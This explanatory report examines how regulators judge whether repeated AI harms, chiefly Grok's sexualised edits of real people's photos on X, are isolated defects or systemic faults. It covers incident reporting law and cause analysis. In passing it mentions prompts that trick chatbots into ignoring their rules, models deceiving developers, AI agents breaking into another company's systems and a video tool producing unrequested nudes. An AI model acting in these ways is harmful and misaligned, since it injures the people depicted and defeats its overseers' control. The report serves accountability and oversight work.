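# Isolated defect or systemic risk: how regulators judge repeated misuse of AI systems

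## What the decision is and what depends on it

When people repeatedly use an AI system to do harm, or the system repeatedly produces harmful output that nobody wanted, companies and regulators have to decide whether the cases are separate defects or result from how the company built and runs the system. The developer can fix separate defects one at a time, but if the cause is how the system was built or is run, fixing the reported cases leaves the source of the harm in place. Companies make this judgement when the first complaints arrive, and regulators make it later, when they choose whether to open an investigation and under which law.

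The main recent example is Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, X users could send Grok's public account a photograph of a real person and ask it in a few words to remove the clothes or change the pose, and the account would publish the result. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from the account in nine days and estimated that at least 1.8 million of them sexualised women. Others showed children. In a reply on 1 January, included in CBS News' *Grok chatbot allowed users to create digitally altered photos of minors*, the Grok account described "isolated cases" in which people had asked for and received pictures of scantily dressed minors. On 26 January the European Commission announced, in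 *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the systemic risks of adding Grok to its service. The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law, puts this duty on platforms with 45 million or more monthly users in the EU.

Grok, xAI's chatbot, called the cases "isolated" in an answer to a user. Stefan Turkheimer of RAINN, an American organisation against sexual violence, attributed the word to xAI and told CBS News that the company was minimising the harm. xAI's own reply to CBS was "Legacy Media Lies". Grok also produced an "apology" for a sexualised image of two young girls. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok’s “apology”* (2026) reported that a user had prompted the chatbot to write it. On 2 January, the site's reporters could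 find no acknowledgement of the problem from xAI or Musk. Text from a chatbot is weak evidence of what its maker believes, so "isolated" should not be treated as a statement by xAI.

In X's first official response, on 3 January, its safety team said that the platform removes illegal content and permanently suspends accounts. The statement, covered in Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026; CSAM is child sexual abuse material), added that anyone prompting Grok for such content "will suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". Musk used nearly the same words in reply to a user who had compared blaming Grok to blaming a pen for bad writing, according to VOI's *Ask Grok to Create Sexual Content, Elon Musk Warns Users*.

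Counting cases can refute the claim that misuse is isolated, but even millions of cases would not refute the pen comparison, which is about responsibility. To answer that comparison, an assessor has to examine the system itself.

### Basic terms

As of July 2025 there was no consensus on what counts as an AI incident, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). That paper's working definition includes near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that drafts common standards for its member countries, separates actual from potential harm. Its *Name it to tame it* defines an incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, and a hazard as one that could plausibly lead to harm. The first two entries below follow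 the OECD's distinction.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | An event in which an AI system's output or use caused harm | Grok's account publishes a sexualised image of two young girls on 28 December 2025 |
| Hazard | A circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident | An image editor will undress anyone in a photograph, but nobody has asked it to yet |
| Misuse | A person uses the system to cause harm or break the law | A pupil asks for a nude version of a classmate's photograph |
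| Malfunction | The system fails a user who meant no harm | ChatGPT wrongly connects a Norwegian man with child murder |
| Isolated defect | A fault whose cause lies in one case or a narrow set of conditions, so that fixing it ends the problem | One wrong database entry makes a chatbot misstate one person's birthday |
| Systematic fault | One cause in design, training, safeguards or management that keeps producing incidents of the same kind | An image editor has no check for whether a photograph shows a real person |
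| Patch | A change the developer makes in response to reported cases | In mid-January 2026 X stops Grok's account from putting real people in bikinis |

These definitions don't specify what counts as one incident. The OECD also runs a monitor that compiles public reports, and its entry *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) treats around 3 million images, published between 29 December and 9 January, as a single incident with no recurrence. A database that logged each victim's complaint would show the same event repeated thousands of times. Regulators therefore need to know how a database separates incidents before they can learn much from the number it records.

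How serious the misuse appears also depends on what counts as harm. Musk said on 14 January that he was not aware of any naked underage images, Lawfare reported. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning research group, estimated that Grok had made more than 23,000 sexualised images of children, according to figures reported on 22 January. Both statements could be true, because the Center also counted images of people in underwear or swimwear, as Conger and colleagues explain.

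Misuse is harder to distinguish from malfunction in practice than in theory. CBS News reported that a writer for The Verge tested an xAI video tool in August 2025 and said it produced nude deepfakes of Taylor Swift that the writer had not requested. If the writer had requested them, the same output would have been misuse. This is one tester's account of a different feature from the one on X, so it cannot show that Grok undressed people unprompted in January. It is some evidence, though, that such pictures can appear when the user doesn't want them.

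A finding of misuse does not rule out a systematic fault, because the fault is in the system whether the people who trigger it are malicious, curious or careless. X could have been right to suspend every account that asked for illegal images and still have had a faulty product.

### Three meanings of "systemic"

People call a problem "systemic" to mean that one fault causes many cases. Engineers call this "systematic". Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary, defines it as a failure with a deterministic link to a cause that only a change in design, manufacturing, procedures, documentation or the like can remove. A technical report from the standards body ISO adds that repair without modification usually leaves the cause in place, and that anyone can reproduce the failure by recreating the conditions. Its example is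 the software bug. The report also warns readers not to confuse "systematic" with "systemic". IADC Lexicon's *Systemic Failure*, an entry in an oil-drilling glossary, reprints this warning but lists both definitions under "systemic".

The engineering definition must be somewhat looser for chatbots because their output is partly random, so a prompt that succeeds once may fail the next time. A fault that produces harm on one try in five is still systematic if the rate holds steady, and a single failed attempt to reproduce it proves little.

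"Systemic" can also refer to the size and reach of the harm, whether or not the harm has a single cause. EU law uses the word in roughly this way, though the DSA and the AI Act define its limits differently. The DSA covers, among other things, the spread of illegal content and damage to fundamental rights on very large platforms.

The oldest technical meaning of systemic risk comes from finance, where the worry is failure that spreads from one part of a system to another. Kaufman and Scott defined it as the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts", a definition that *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) calls one of the most cited. The standard example is the bank runs of the 1930s, when the failure of local banks set off failures across the financial system. Schwarcz (2008) described one event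 setting off a chain of losses.

A fault can be systematic without creating systemic risk, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a popular chatbot gets the date of a public holiday wrong because of one bad line of code. Millions of people see the error, and every case has the same cause, so the fault is systematic. But an engineer can fix it quickly, and it does almost no harm to society. A bank run damages the whole economy, even though the banks that fail later need not share a defect with the first and may have been sound until frightened depositors withdrew their money.

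A single severe incident can also matter more than many minor ones. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by over 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. One confirmed case of such help would be an emergency, even among many harmless conversations. But Hacker and colleagues conclude that even a harm as serious as ChatGPT connecting a Norwegian man with child murder may not be systemic if it remains exceptional.

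The Grok case also had an early warning, the image of the two girls, which dates from 28 December, three days before use of the feature took off. It was a single incident, but an assessor who had asked why the request succeeded and then tried similar ones could have learned whether the feature would do the same to any photograph.

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, and say that these categories can overlap and don't cover every risk. By "systemic" they mean risks from the widespread deployment of capable AI across society and the economy, such as the loss of jobs or of people's ability to decide for themselves. They note in a footnote that the EU's AI Act uses the word differently. They discuss sexual deepfakes in their chapter on malicious use, while the European Commission is investigating the same kind of image as a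 systemic risk. These classifications are compatible, because the first is about how the harm comes about and the second is about a company's legal duties. The expert report is therefore not evidence that deepfakes fall outside the Commission's meaning of "systemic".

### Four criteria and four levels

Hacker and colleagues, two legal scholars and a philosopher, have made the fullest attempt to define when an AI problem stops being local. They developed four criteria, drawing on definitions from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems.

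The first criterion is the scale and scope of the expected damage. The second is collective harm, meaning damage to a group or an institution that exceeds the sum of the individual injuries. For example, a court may no longer be able to trust documentary evidence, a harm that cannot be seen in any one false document. The third is irreversibility. In the paper's example of discrimination, apologies and model updates cannot undo the effects of systematic exclusion. The fourth is complexity, meaning connections between parts that let harm cascade and make it hard to predict or contain.

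Grok meets some of these criteria more clearly than others. Scale is not in serious doubt. The harm can fairly be called irreversible, since strangers can copy and keep the pictures, and Turkheimer said survivors tell him that "it feels like it will never end". The evidence for complexity is how suddenly the number of images rose. Conger and colleagues report that Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and about fourteen times as many in the nine days from then on. A forecast based on December's traffic would have been badly wrong within a week. Collective harm is harder to show, because it calls for evidence that, for example, women as a group now post fewer photographs or avoid public roles, which a count of images cannot provide.

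The criteria have a weakness as a test because Hacker and colleagues set no threshold for any of them and do not say how many a case must meet. They apply the framework to discrimination, false statements by chatbots and environmental damage, and all three qualify as systemic, at least at scale. The framework excludes a single bad output, but it gives much less help with the cases that trouble regulators, where there are several hundred incidents and nobody knows whether there will be more.

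The authors also distinguish four levels at which systemic risk can arise:

- A single model or platform, when so many services depend on it that one failure reaches all of them. A biased language model might distort hiring, lending and content moderation at once.
- Several models that fail together, for instance because their developers trained them on similar data. Trading systems that all sell at the same moment would make a market panic worse.
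- A model inside a large platform, where the platform spreads what the model produces. Hacker and colleagues call Grok on X "a nearly perfect example".
- A model inside an institution such as a police force or a bank. Predictive policing can carry past bias into decisions about where to send officers.

The levels are useful because they help identify where a repair has to happen. In the ISO report's example, a valve that fails to close is dangerous only if it belongs to a safety system that needs it closed. The comparison is not exact, because an image model that will undress people is harmful in any setting, but the model's setting changed how far the harm went. Imran Ahmed, who heads the Center for Countering Digital Hate, told the *New York Times* that earlier "nudifying" tools never had Grok's distribution, ease of use or integration into a large platform. On this view, the repair requires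 both retraining the model and revisiting X's decision to let the account publish its pictures automatically and in public.

### What the classification changes

If the cases are isolated misuse, responsibility for acting lies with the users who broke the law, the police and the moderators who take the pictures down. X took this position in its statement of 3 January. The position has a reasonable case behind it, since a person who asks for a picture of a neighbour undressed knows what they are doing and could have used another tool, and a company cannot foresee every request. But comparing Grok to a pen fails because Grok's account made the pictures itself and posted them publicly.

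If the problem is systemic in the DSA's sense, the duty to act shifts to the platform and begins before anyone complains. The European Commission is examining whether X should have sent it a risk assessment of Grok's functions before launching them. The remedy also changes, because suspending an account deals with one user, whereas a systematic fault, as engineers define it, goes away only when someone changes the design or the procedures.

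The penalties also differ in scale. A user risks suspension or prosecution. A platform that breaches the DSA can be fined up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, and the fine must be proportionate to the nature, gravity, recurrence and duration of the infringement, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). "Recurrence" there refers to the company's breach, so three million images could stem from one infringement. Nor does one image by itself prove that a company failed to assess its risks. In the first decision to find a breach of the DSA, on 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X 120 million euros over other matters, including its misleading blue checkmarks, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*.

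### What each mistake costs

If regulators treat a systemic problem as a series of isolated cases, the cause remains and more people are harmed. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, read the three annual risk reports that X had produced under the DSA and found that none assessed Grok. In one, X called child abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread on the platform a "low risk item". That rating may have been defensible for the risks X counted, but leaving out Grok was the larger error. Vergnolle argues that the safeguards "were not missing by accident" and that the company removed them or never built them. Part of her evidence consists of allegations in lawsuits and press accounts of internal documents, which no court has tested, but her finding that the reports omitted Grok does not rely on it.

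The opposite mistake is to treat a passing defect as a systemic risk. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers leave people exposed to harm if they wait for conclusive data, but may entrench ineffective or harmful measures if they act too early. For example, a rule against editing any photograph of a person would stop a great deal of innocent retouching. Investigations also take time and staff. The Commission's Grok case was still open in early December 2026, more than ten months after it began, and a regulator that investigated every cluster of complaints this way would complete few investigations. Hacker and colleagues add that a loose concept of systemic risk offers little practical guidance, and they cite critics who fear that overlapping risk assessments will burden companies and create only the appearance of control.

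A regulator that overreacts harms the company and its lawful users, but the company can switch a feature back on within a day. Underreacting harms the people in the photographs, and nobody can recall an image that strangers have saved. This difference is a good argument for restricting a feature temporarily while the facts are unclear, but a weaker one for permanent rules, which are harder to undo if the diagnosis is wrong.

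## Collecting the reports of incidents

An assessor rarely starts with a full record of what an AI system has done. Journalists report some incidents and victims complain about others, but the assessor usually cannot get the company's logs, which would show far more. Before judging whether incidents share a cause, the assessor needs to know which incidents the available sources could have recorded.

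### Where reports come from

The best-known public collections of AI incidents rely heavily on the news. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, recalls starting the AI Incident Database in 2018 because companies kept repeating the same mistakes and had no shared record to learn from. Members of the public submit cases, and editors decide which to include. The AIAAIC Repository focuses more on social effects and accountability, while the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor gathers reports from the world's news media in near real time. When Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) combined the three in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, 7,027 entries came from the OECD monitor, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 1,200 from the AI Incident Database. All three cover incidents worldwide, so the gap must come largely from how each collects and selects cases.

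In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim find that AI incident databases often lack the information needed to learn from a failure. Most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, whereas dam engineers and several government programmes supply information to the American directory of dam failures. Journalists can establish that a chatbot did something harmful, but they seldom know which safeguard failed.

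Complaints can cover cases that newspapers wouldn't report. Many companies collect them, along with bug reports, and McGregor calls these records "incident analogues" because they serve some of the purposes of an incident log without using the word "harm". But Wei and Heim report that some developers have no channel for reporting harm, and that existing forms don't always capture what happened. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, has opened its own complaint and whistleblower tools. A woman who doesn't know that a stranger has altered her photograph can't report it through any of these channels.

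Outside researchers can find a fault before it hurts anyone, as the Verge writer did when testing one feature of xAI's video tool. Wei and Heim expect that only experts will discover some hazards, which may call for a reporting channel separate from the one for users. But a test can't measure how often ordinary users run into the fault.

Companies know the most about incidents, and they choose what to publish. Vergnolle found that X's annual risk reports under the DSA left out Grok. But OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's systems in July 2026, and also told the AI Office, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026).

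A regulator with legal powers can request information that companies leave out. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November how many safety incidents they had had, where the EU was affected and what they had changed. Companies can still give poor answers. Wei and Heim describe how American carmakers responded to vague demands for documents about defects with misleading language and denials. In one case, the carmaker later recalled cars for the fault that the regulator had identified.

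### What companies must report

European and Californian law now require some developers to report incidents without being asked. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 55 of the Act sets the reporting duty for the most capable general-purpose models, and Article 73 sets it for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives model providers a voluntary way to show that they comply with Article 55. California's duty comes from SB 53, a law on frontier models enacted in September 2025.

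| Duty | Who reports, and to whom | What counts | Deadline for the first report | Several minor cases of one kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | No rule on grouping |
| Code of Practice | Providers that signed its safety chapter, to the same bodies | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | No separate report, but a report on a serious incident should include related patterns of near misses |
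| AI Act, Article 73 (not yet in practical effect) | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities or, for some systems, the AI Office | Serious incidents | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | Only if together they amount to a serious incident |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers, to California's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No rule on grouping |

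Sources give different start dates for the reporting duty in Article 73. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* still gives the original date, 2 August 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has since moved the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the new schedule as covering sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 73 is in a later chapter, so a lawyer could argue that it kept its original start date. That would make little practical difference, because the delayed sections include the test for which systems are high-risk. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas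 Banka, also gives the later dates for the reporting duty.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) comes closest of these texts to a rule for repeated cases. It is still listed as a draft, so the details may change. It would make breaches of fundamental rights reportable only when they interfere significantly with those rights "on a large scale", and a provider can't know whether it has reached that threshold without adding its cases together. If the same operator's unlawful practice harms people's collective interests in at least three member states at once, it may be a "widespread infringement", which reduces the reporting deadline from 15 days to two. The infringement must also qualify as a serious incident.

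The Commission wants Article 73 to help authorities spot "potentially harmful patterns" early, but a high reporting threshold makes this harder. The Commission justifies the threshold on the grounds that authorities would otherwise receive a flow of reports that call for no action, which is a fair concern for a small office. However, early patterns consist of the minor cases that providers are allowed not to report, and a provider that records each complaint separately may never notice that the problem has become large-scale.

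Under the Commission's draft, a system would count as having caused harm only if people used it as intended or misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way. Once a company has received several complaints about one kind of request, it can hardly call the next such request unforeseeable.

These duties would have produced little information about Grok. If xAI's model counts as one with systemic risk, Article 55 already applied in January 2026, but the AI Office had no power to enforce it until August. Article 73 would probably not have helped even if it had been in force, since editing photographs for the public is not among the listed high-risk uses. The Omnibus puts the AI Office in charge of systems, such as Grok on X, that are built into very large platforms. This determines who receives a report, but doesn't make the system high-risk.

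California's threshold is higher still. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over a billion dollars of damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Sexualised pictures of real people fit none of the four, however many there are. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define critical safety incidents identically. Arnold and Llerena doubt that even OpenAI's July break-in clearly qualified. They also object that a company may have to investigate to find out whether an incident meets the definition, although the purpose of a report is to start an investigation.

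### Choices in designing a reporting system

Wei and Heim looked for lessons in the incident reporting systems of nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power, pesticides and healthcare. They compared the systems on seven points: the purpose, who reports to whom, the type of incident, how far the danger has to develop before anyone reports it, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters stay anonymous and what happens after a report. They did not weigh costs against benefits, so their study can't settle whether AI needs such a system.

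The purpose of an incident reporting system limits most of the other choices in its design. A system can help people learn from failures or hold companies to account, but Wei and Heim found that few do both. An engineer who expects a fine will not report a mistake voluntarily. Wei and Heim conclude that a government wanting both may need two separate systems.

For repeated misuse, the most important choice is what people may report. Near misses far outnumber injuries. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, under 1 per cent of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82 per cent caused none. A system limited to serious harm would have discarded nearly all of those reports, including any that showed the same fault recurring. Most of the safety systems they reviewed also do not cover breaches of people's rights, perhaps because people, not machines, used to commit them. For example,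 a sexualised picture of a real person would be hard to report in a system designed for crashes and overdoses.

The pesticide industry offers a model for reporting harm that is scattered among many people. Farm workers, doctors, poison control centres, laboratories and state governments all report or share data, since each sees only part of the damage. With deepfakes, a school may know about one picture, the police about another and the platform about the account that made both. Taking reports from more sources brings in more of this information, but also more duplicates and more complaints unrelated to safety.

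### How developers respond, according to the press

Popchanovska and colleagues studied what happens after an AI incident. They took one news article for each of the 9,705 entries in the three collections and had a language model, GPT-5-mini, list every response to the incident the article mentioned. It found none in 2,803 entries. It then sorted the responses in 6,893 of the others into 32 types, with up to five types per entry.

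Investigation was the most common response, appearing in 30 to 43 per cent of classified entries, depending on the collection. Lawsuits, prosecutions and regulators' actions together appeared in 34 to 45 per cent. Restrictions on a system or its use, such as switching off a feature, appeared in 20 to 25 per cent, and open denial or avoidance in 3 to 4 per cent. These articles therefore reported legal or regulatory action more often than a developer withdrawing or limiting its product.

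Developers may fix or deny problems more often than news articles show. Retraining a model happens inside a company and rarely makes the news, whereas a lawsuit is public from the day someone files it. Denial can also go unreported, because a company that says nothing may never prompt an article. The authors acknowledge both biases and warn that they recorded what articles reported, without checking whether a company kept its promise or whether the harm stopped.

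The choice of article also distorts the records. Each entry is based on the first linked article, which will often predate the developer's response. In the Grok case, a record based on an article from 2 January 2026 would show no response from xAI and miss the patch released about two weeks later.

The sorting is reasonably reliable for broad totals. Another language model checked a sample of the extracted responses against the articles and rated 87 per cent of them faithful. Two people who labelled the same 300 entries chose identical sets of types for only 81, so differences of a few percentage points between types mean little, although the model's labels matched each person's more closely than the two people's labels matched each other.

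### How the record misleads

A surge of reports may reflect more harm or more interest from editors. By the time coverage of Grok's pictures took off in January 2026, the harm had also grown enormously, but a chart of articles by publication date could not have distinguished growing harm from growing interest. Dating each case by when the system produced the output removes part of the problem, but incidents that never interested a reporter are still missing. Popchanovska and colleagues also expect the press to over-report cases that end in court or in a fine.

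Counting entries can overstate or understate a problem. Popchanovska and colleagues did not remove duplicates across collections, so their 9,705 entries describe fewer events than that. The OECD has a single entry for the Grok images, so comparing developers by number of entries would give that episode the same weight as one invented legal citation.

A small number of public reports is weak evidence that a problem is isolated when people use the feature in private. Conger and colleagues could count Grok's pictures because its account posted them publicly. If users had made the same pictures in a private app, the evidence would have been in the company's logs and on the users' phones, and outsiders might have seen only a few dozen complaints.

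Arnold and Llerena point out that as long as reporting stays almost entirely voluntary, companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. A developer with ten published incidents may have a more dangerous product than a rival with none, or it may have better monitoring and more honest staff. If a regulator ranked companies by their disclosures, they would soon disclose less.

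### Whether compulsory reporting makes companies less candid

Some people who want better incident data doubt that legal pressure will produce it. McGregor, who has spent eight years asking companies to share incidents, thinks liability is the main obstacle. A claimant's lawyer would want an honest account of what went wrong and why, so the people who understand a failure best have a reason not to write it down. Wei and Heim cite evidence that firms fearing litigation may deliberately keep fewer documents. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but that statement does not keep the report out of a court case.

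Airlines must report certain accidents to the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots and other staff can also report mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the space agency NASA runs. NASA has no power over airlines and removes identifying details from the reports. The FAA has agreed, with some exceptions, not to use them for enforcement. The system has received over two million reports since 1975, and Wei and Heim say that the reports included information no other source had.

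The system doesn't always work in other industries. American railways have a copy, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim think AI developers might be as reluctant, since they compete fiercely and already guard details of their models. Mandatory reporting also has a better record than the objection implies. Manufacturers submit an estimated 90 per cent of the reports in the main American database of problems with drugs and medical devices, and they do so because the law requires it. One study found that consumer complaints of identity theft fell by about 10 per cent under laws that made companies report data breaches to state attorneys general.

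Both approaches are therefore worth having, with compulsory reports for grave harm and protected ones for near misses. The case for protection is weaker when misuse is repeated. McGregor describes aviation's principle as treating the first time something bad happens as a chance to learn, not an occasion for punishment. That leniency is much harder to extend to the hundredth complaint about the same feature. Confidentiality also has to be narrow, because an assessor can do without the name of the engineer who reports a fault but needs the product's name and version to see that ten reports concern the same product.

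### What each record needs

Existing reporting duties don't guarantee comparable records. Arnold and Llerena say that the American state laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. An assessor needs at least six pieces of information to compare one incident with another.

| Field | What to record | What remains unclear without it |
|---|---|---|
| System version | The model and release, with the date of the last change | Whether two incidents involve the same product |
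| Feature | The tool the person used, such as Grok's public account on X or xAI's separate video tool | Which part needs repair |
| Request type | What the user asked for, in what form, or that they did not ask for the harmful output | Whether the case is misuse or malfunction |
| Harm | Who suffered what, or that it was a near miss | Whether two counts cover the same thing, for example nudity alone or underwear as well |
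| Date | When the system produced the output, not when an article appeared | Whether the incident came before or after a patch |
| Safeguards in force | The filters, blocked requests and account limits active at the time | Whether a safeguard failed or never existed |

Victims and journalists can often report which feature was used, what harm it caused and when. Usually only the company can say which version was running and what safeguards it had, and a single update can replace both. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a provider investigating an incident must not alter the system in ways that could affect later study of the cause until it has informed the authorities. The Commission's draft guidance counts software updates and changes to log files as possible alterations. The rule will cover only high-risk systems, and will not apply before December 2027. For an image editor like Grok's,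 a regulator has to ask for details of the version and its safeguards before the company replaces the version that caused the harm.

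## Deciding which incidents share a cause

Repeated complaints about an AI system point to a systematic fault only if they share a cause, because any product with millions of users attracts a steady flow of unrelated complaints. Popchanovska and colleagues write that many prominent AI failures "are not isolated incidents" and reflect deeper weaknesses in how companies build and run AI. They assume this in their study of companies' responses rather than test it, so an assessor still has to check whether each group of cases has a common cause.

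### Common and special causes

Factories faced this problem a century ago. Walter Shewhart, a physicist who worked on quality control for the Bell telephone companies, distinguished the variation always present in a production process from variation with a particular, traceable source. The statistician W. Edwards Deming later named the sources of these two kinds of variation common causes and special causes. A machine design that spoils a few parts every day is a common cause, while a bad delivery of steel is a special cause. An engineer can trace and remove a special cause, but reducing the harm from a common cause requires changing the process. Deming held that managers had to make such changes, because workers don't control the process.

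Shewhart used the control chart to distinguish chance variation from variation with a specific cause. If a share p of items is normally defective and an inspector checks n items a day, the daily defective share should nearly always stay within p ± 3√(p(1−p)/n). Suppose an image service gets 10,000 requests a day and 2 per cent of them produce a harmful picture. Chance alone will keep the daily count between 158 and 242 on almost every day, with an average of 200. A day with 230 needs no special explanation, but a day with 400 does. People on social media copy one another's requests, so real counts will vary more than the formula predicts. Staying within the limits also doesn't make a service safe, since this one produces about 200 harmful pictures on a normal day.

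The distinction affects who gets the blame. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a US federal court fined two lawyers and their firm for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The episode looks like a special cause, two careless lawyers, only when considered alone. Popchanovska and colleagues cite tests in which general-purpose models gave false answers to between 58 and 88 per cent of checkable questions about federal court cases. Those models are now old, but at such rates invented law was their ordinary output, and punishing the lawyers did nothing to make them produce less of it.

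Deming's terms "common cause" and "special cause" can mislead an assessor, because many incidents can share a special cause. A faulty update that is live for one afternoon may produce thousands of bad replies, but the cause is special because it is limited to that update. If faulty updates keep reaching the public, however, the company's approval process is a common cause.

### Sorting the incidents

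Before looking for causes, it helps to sort incidents by how the harm came about. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Hoffmann (2025) identifies six mechanisms from more than 200 entries in the AI Incident Database.

| Mechanism | How the harm arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds the system for a harmful purpose | "Nudify" apps |
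| Misuse | Only the user intends harm | Users of the forum 4chan imitate celebrities' voices with a speech tool to spread hate |
| Attack | Someone breaks into the system or defeats its safeguards | A user writes a prompt that tricks a chatbot into ignoring its rules |
| AI failure | The system makes errors, breaks down or gives biased results | An Arkansas program miscalculates hours of home care for disabled people |
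| Failure of human oversight | People supervising the system don't catch or correct its errors | Staff invalidate English tests after voice software flags 97 per cent of recordings as suspicious |
| Integration harm | A working system does damage in the setting where a company puts it | Starbucks' scheduling software gives workers erratic hours |

In a random sample of 200 incidents, Hoffmann found AI failure in 89, more than any other mechanism. In another 48, the reports had too little detail about the system to distinguish misuse from harm by design. One incident can involve several mechanisms, such as when an attack on a chatbot's safeguards makes misuse possible.

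Grok's image editor is hard to classify. It was a general tool, which suggests misuse, but Hoffmann notes that many cases fall between accident and intent because a developer neglected or recklessly disregarded easily foreseeable harm. Where the evidence is unclear, Hoffmann assumes that the developer meant no harm. That assumption is fair when sorting press reports, but a regulator that can demand a company's internal documents does not need to make it.

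Two incidents with the same mechanism needn't share a cause. Hoffmann counts both the Arkansas program and COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending, as AI failures, but fixing one would not fix the other. The AI Incident Database has a narrower category, the "variant". *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) defines it as an incident with the same causative factors as a known one, similar harms and the same AI systems. For example, if facial recognition software at a military checkpoint misidentified several people, each case after the first would be a variant of it. Each variant gets its own number under the original incident, so editors can group cases and still count each one.

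The database's current rules, set out in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), require the same system but only "substantially similar" causes and harms. If nobody knows which system was involved, or the mechanism differs substantially, editors should normally record the cases as "related" instead, and should not treat that link as proof of a shared cause.

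Before labelling one incident a variant of another, an editor has to judge that their causes are similar, usually from news stories alone. The label therefore isn't proof of a shared cause, and an assessor who counts forty variants and concludes that there must be one cause is arguing in a circle.

### Testing the candidate causes

An assessor can avoid the circle by fixing the list of incidents first and then trying several explanations on it:

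1. List the incidents with their dates, versions and features, including those that don't seem to fit.
2. Write down every plausible cause, at the level of the user, the product and the company.
3. For each cause, ask which incidents would have vanished without it. Atherton and McGregor use a similar "but-for" question to decide whether AI played a part in an event at all.
4. Look for contradictions, meaning incidents that happened without the supposed cause, or places where the cause was present and nothing went wrong.

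Applied to the pictures that Grok made of real people, the third and fourth steps look like this:

| Candidate cause | Incidents that would vanish without it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| User intent | Pictures that users asked for knowing they would cause harm | The tool undresses people when users ask for something else |
| The feature that let anyone edit a stranger's photograph in a public reply | Edits made through Grok's account on X | People make the same pictures just as often with Grok's other tools |
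| Training | Sexualised pictures from every product that uses the model | Another product with the same model and no extra filter refuses the same requests |
| Missing safeguards | Pictures that a check for real people would have stopped | The check was running and the pictures got through |
| Staffing | Pictures made after complaints that nobody had time to read | Staff read the complaints promptly and left the feature on |
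| A commercial decision | Pictures made after managers knew of the harm and kept the feature for its traffic | Records show that managers did not know |

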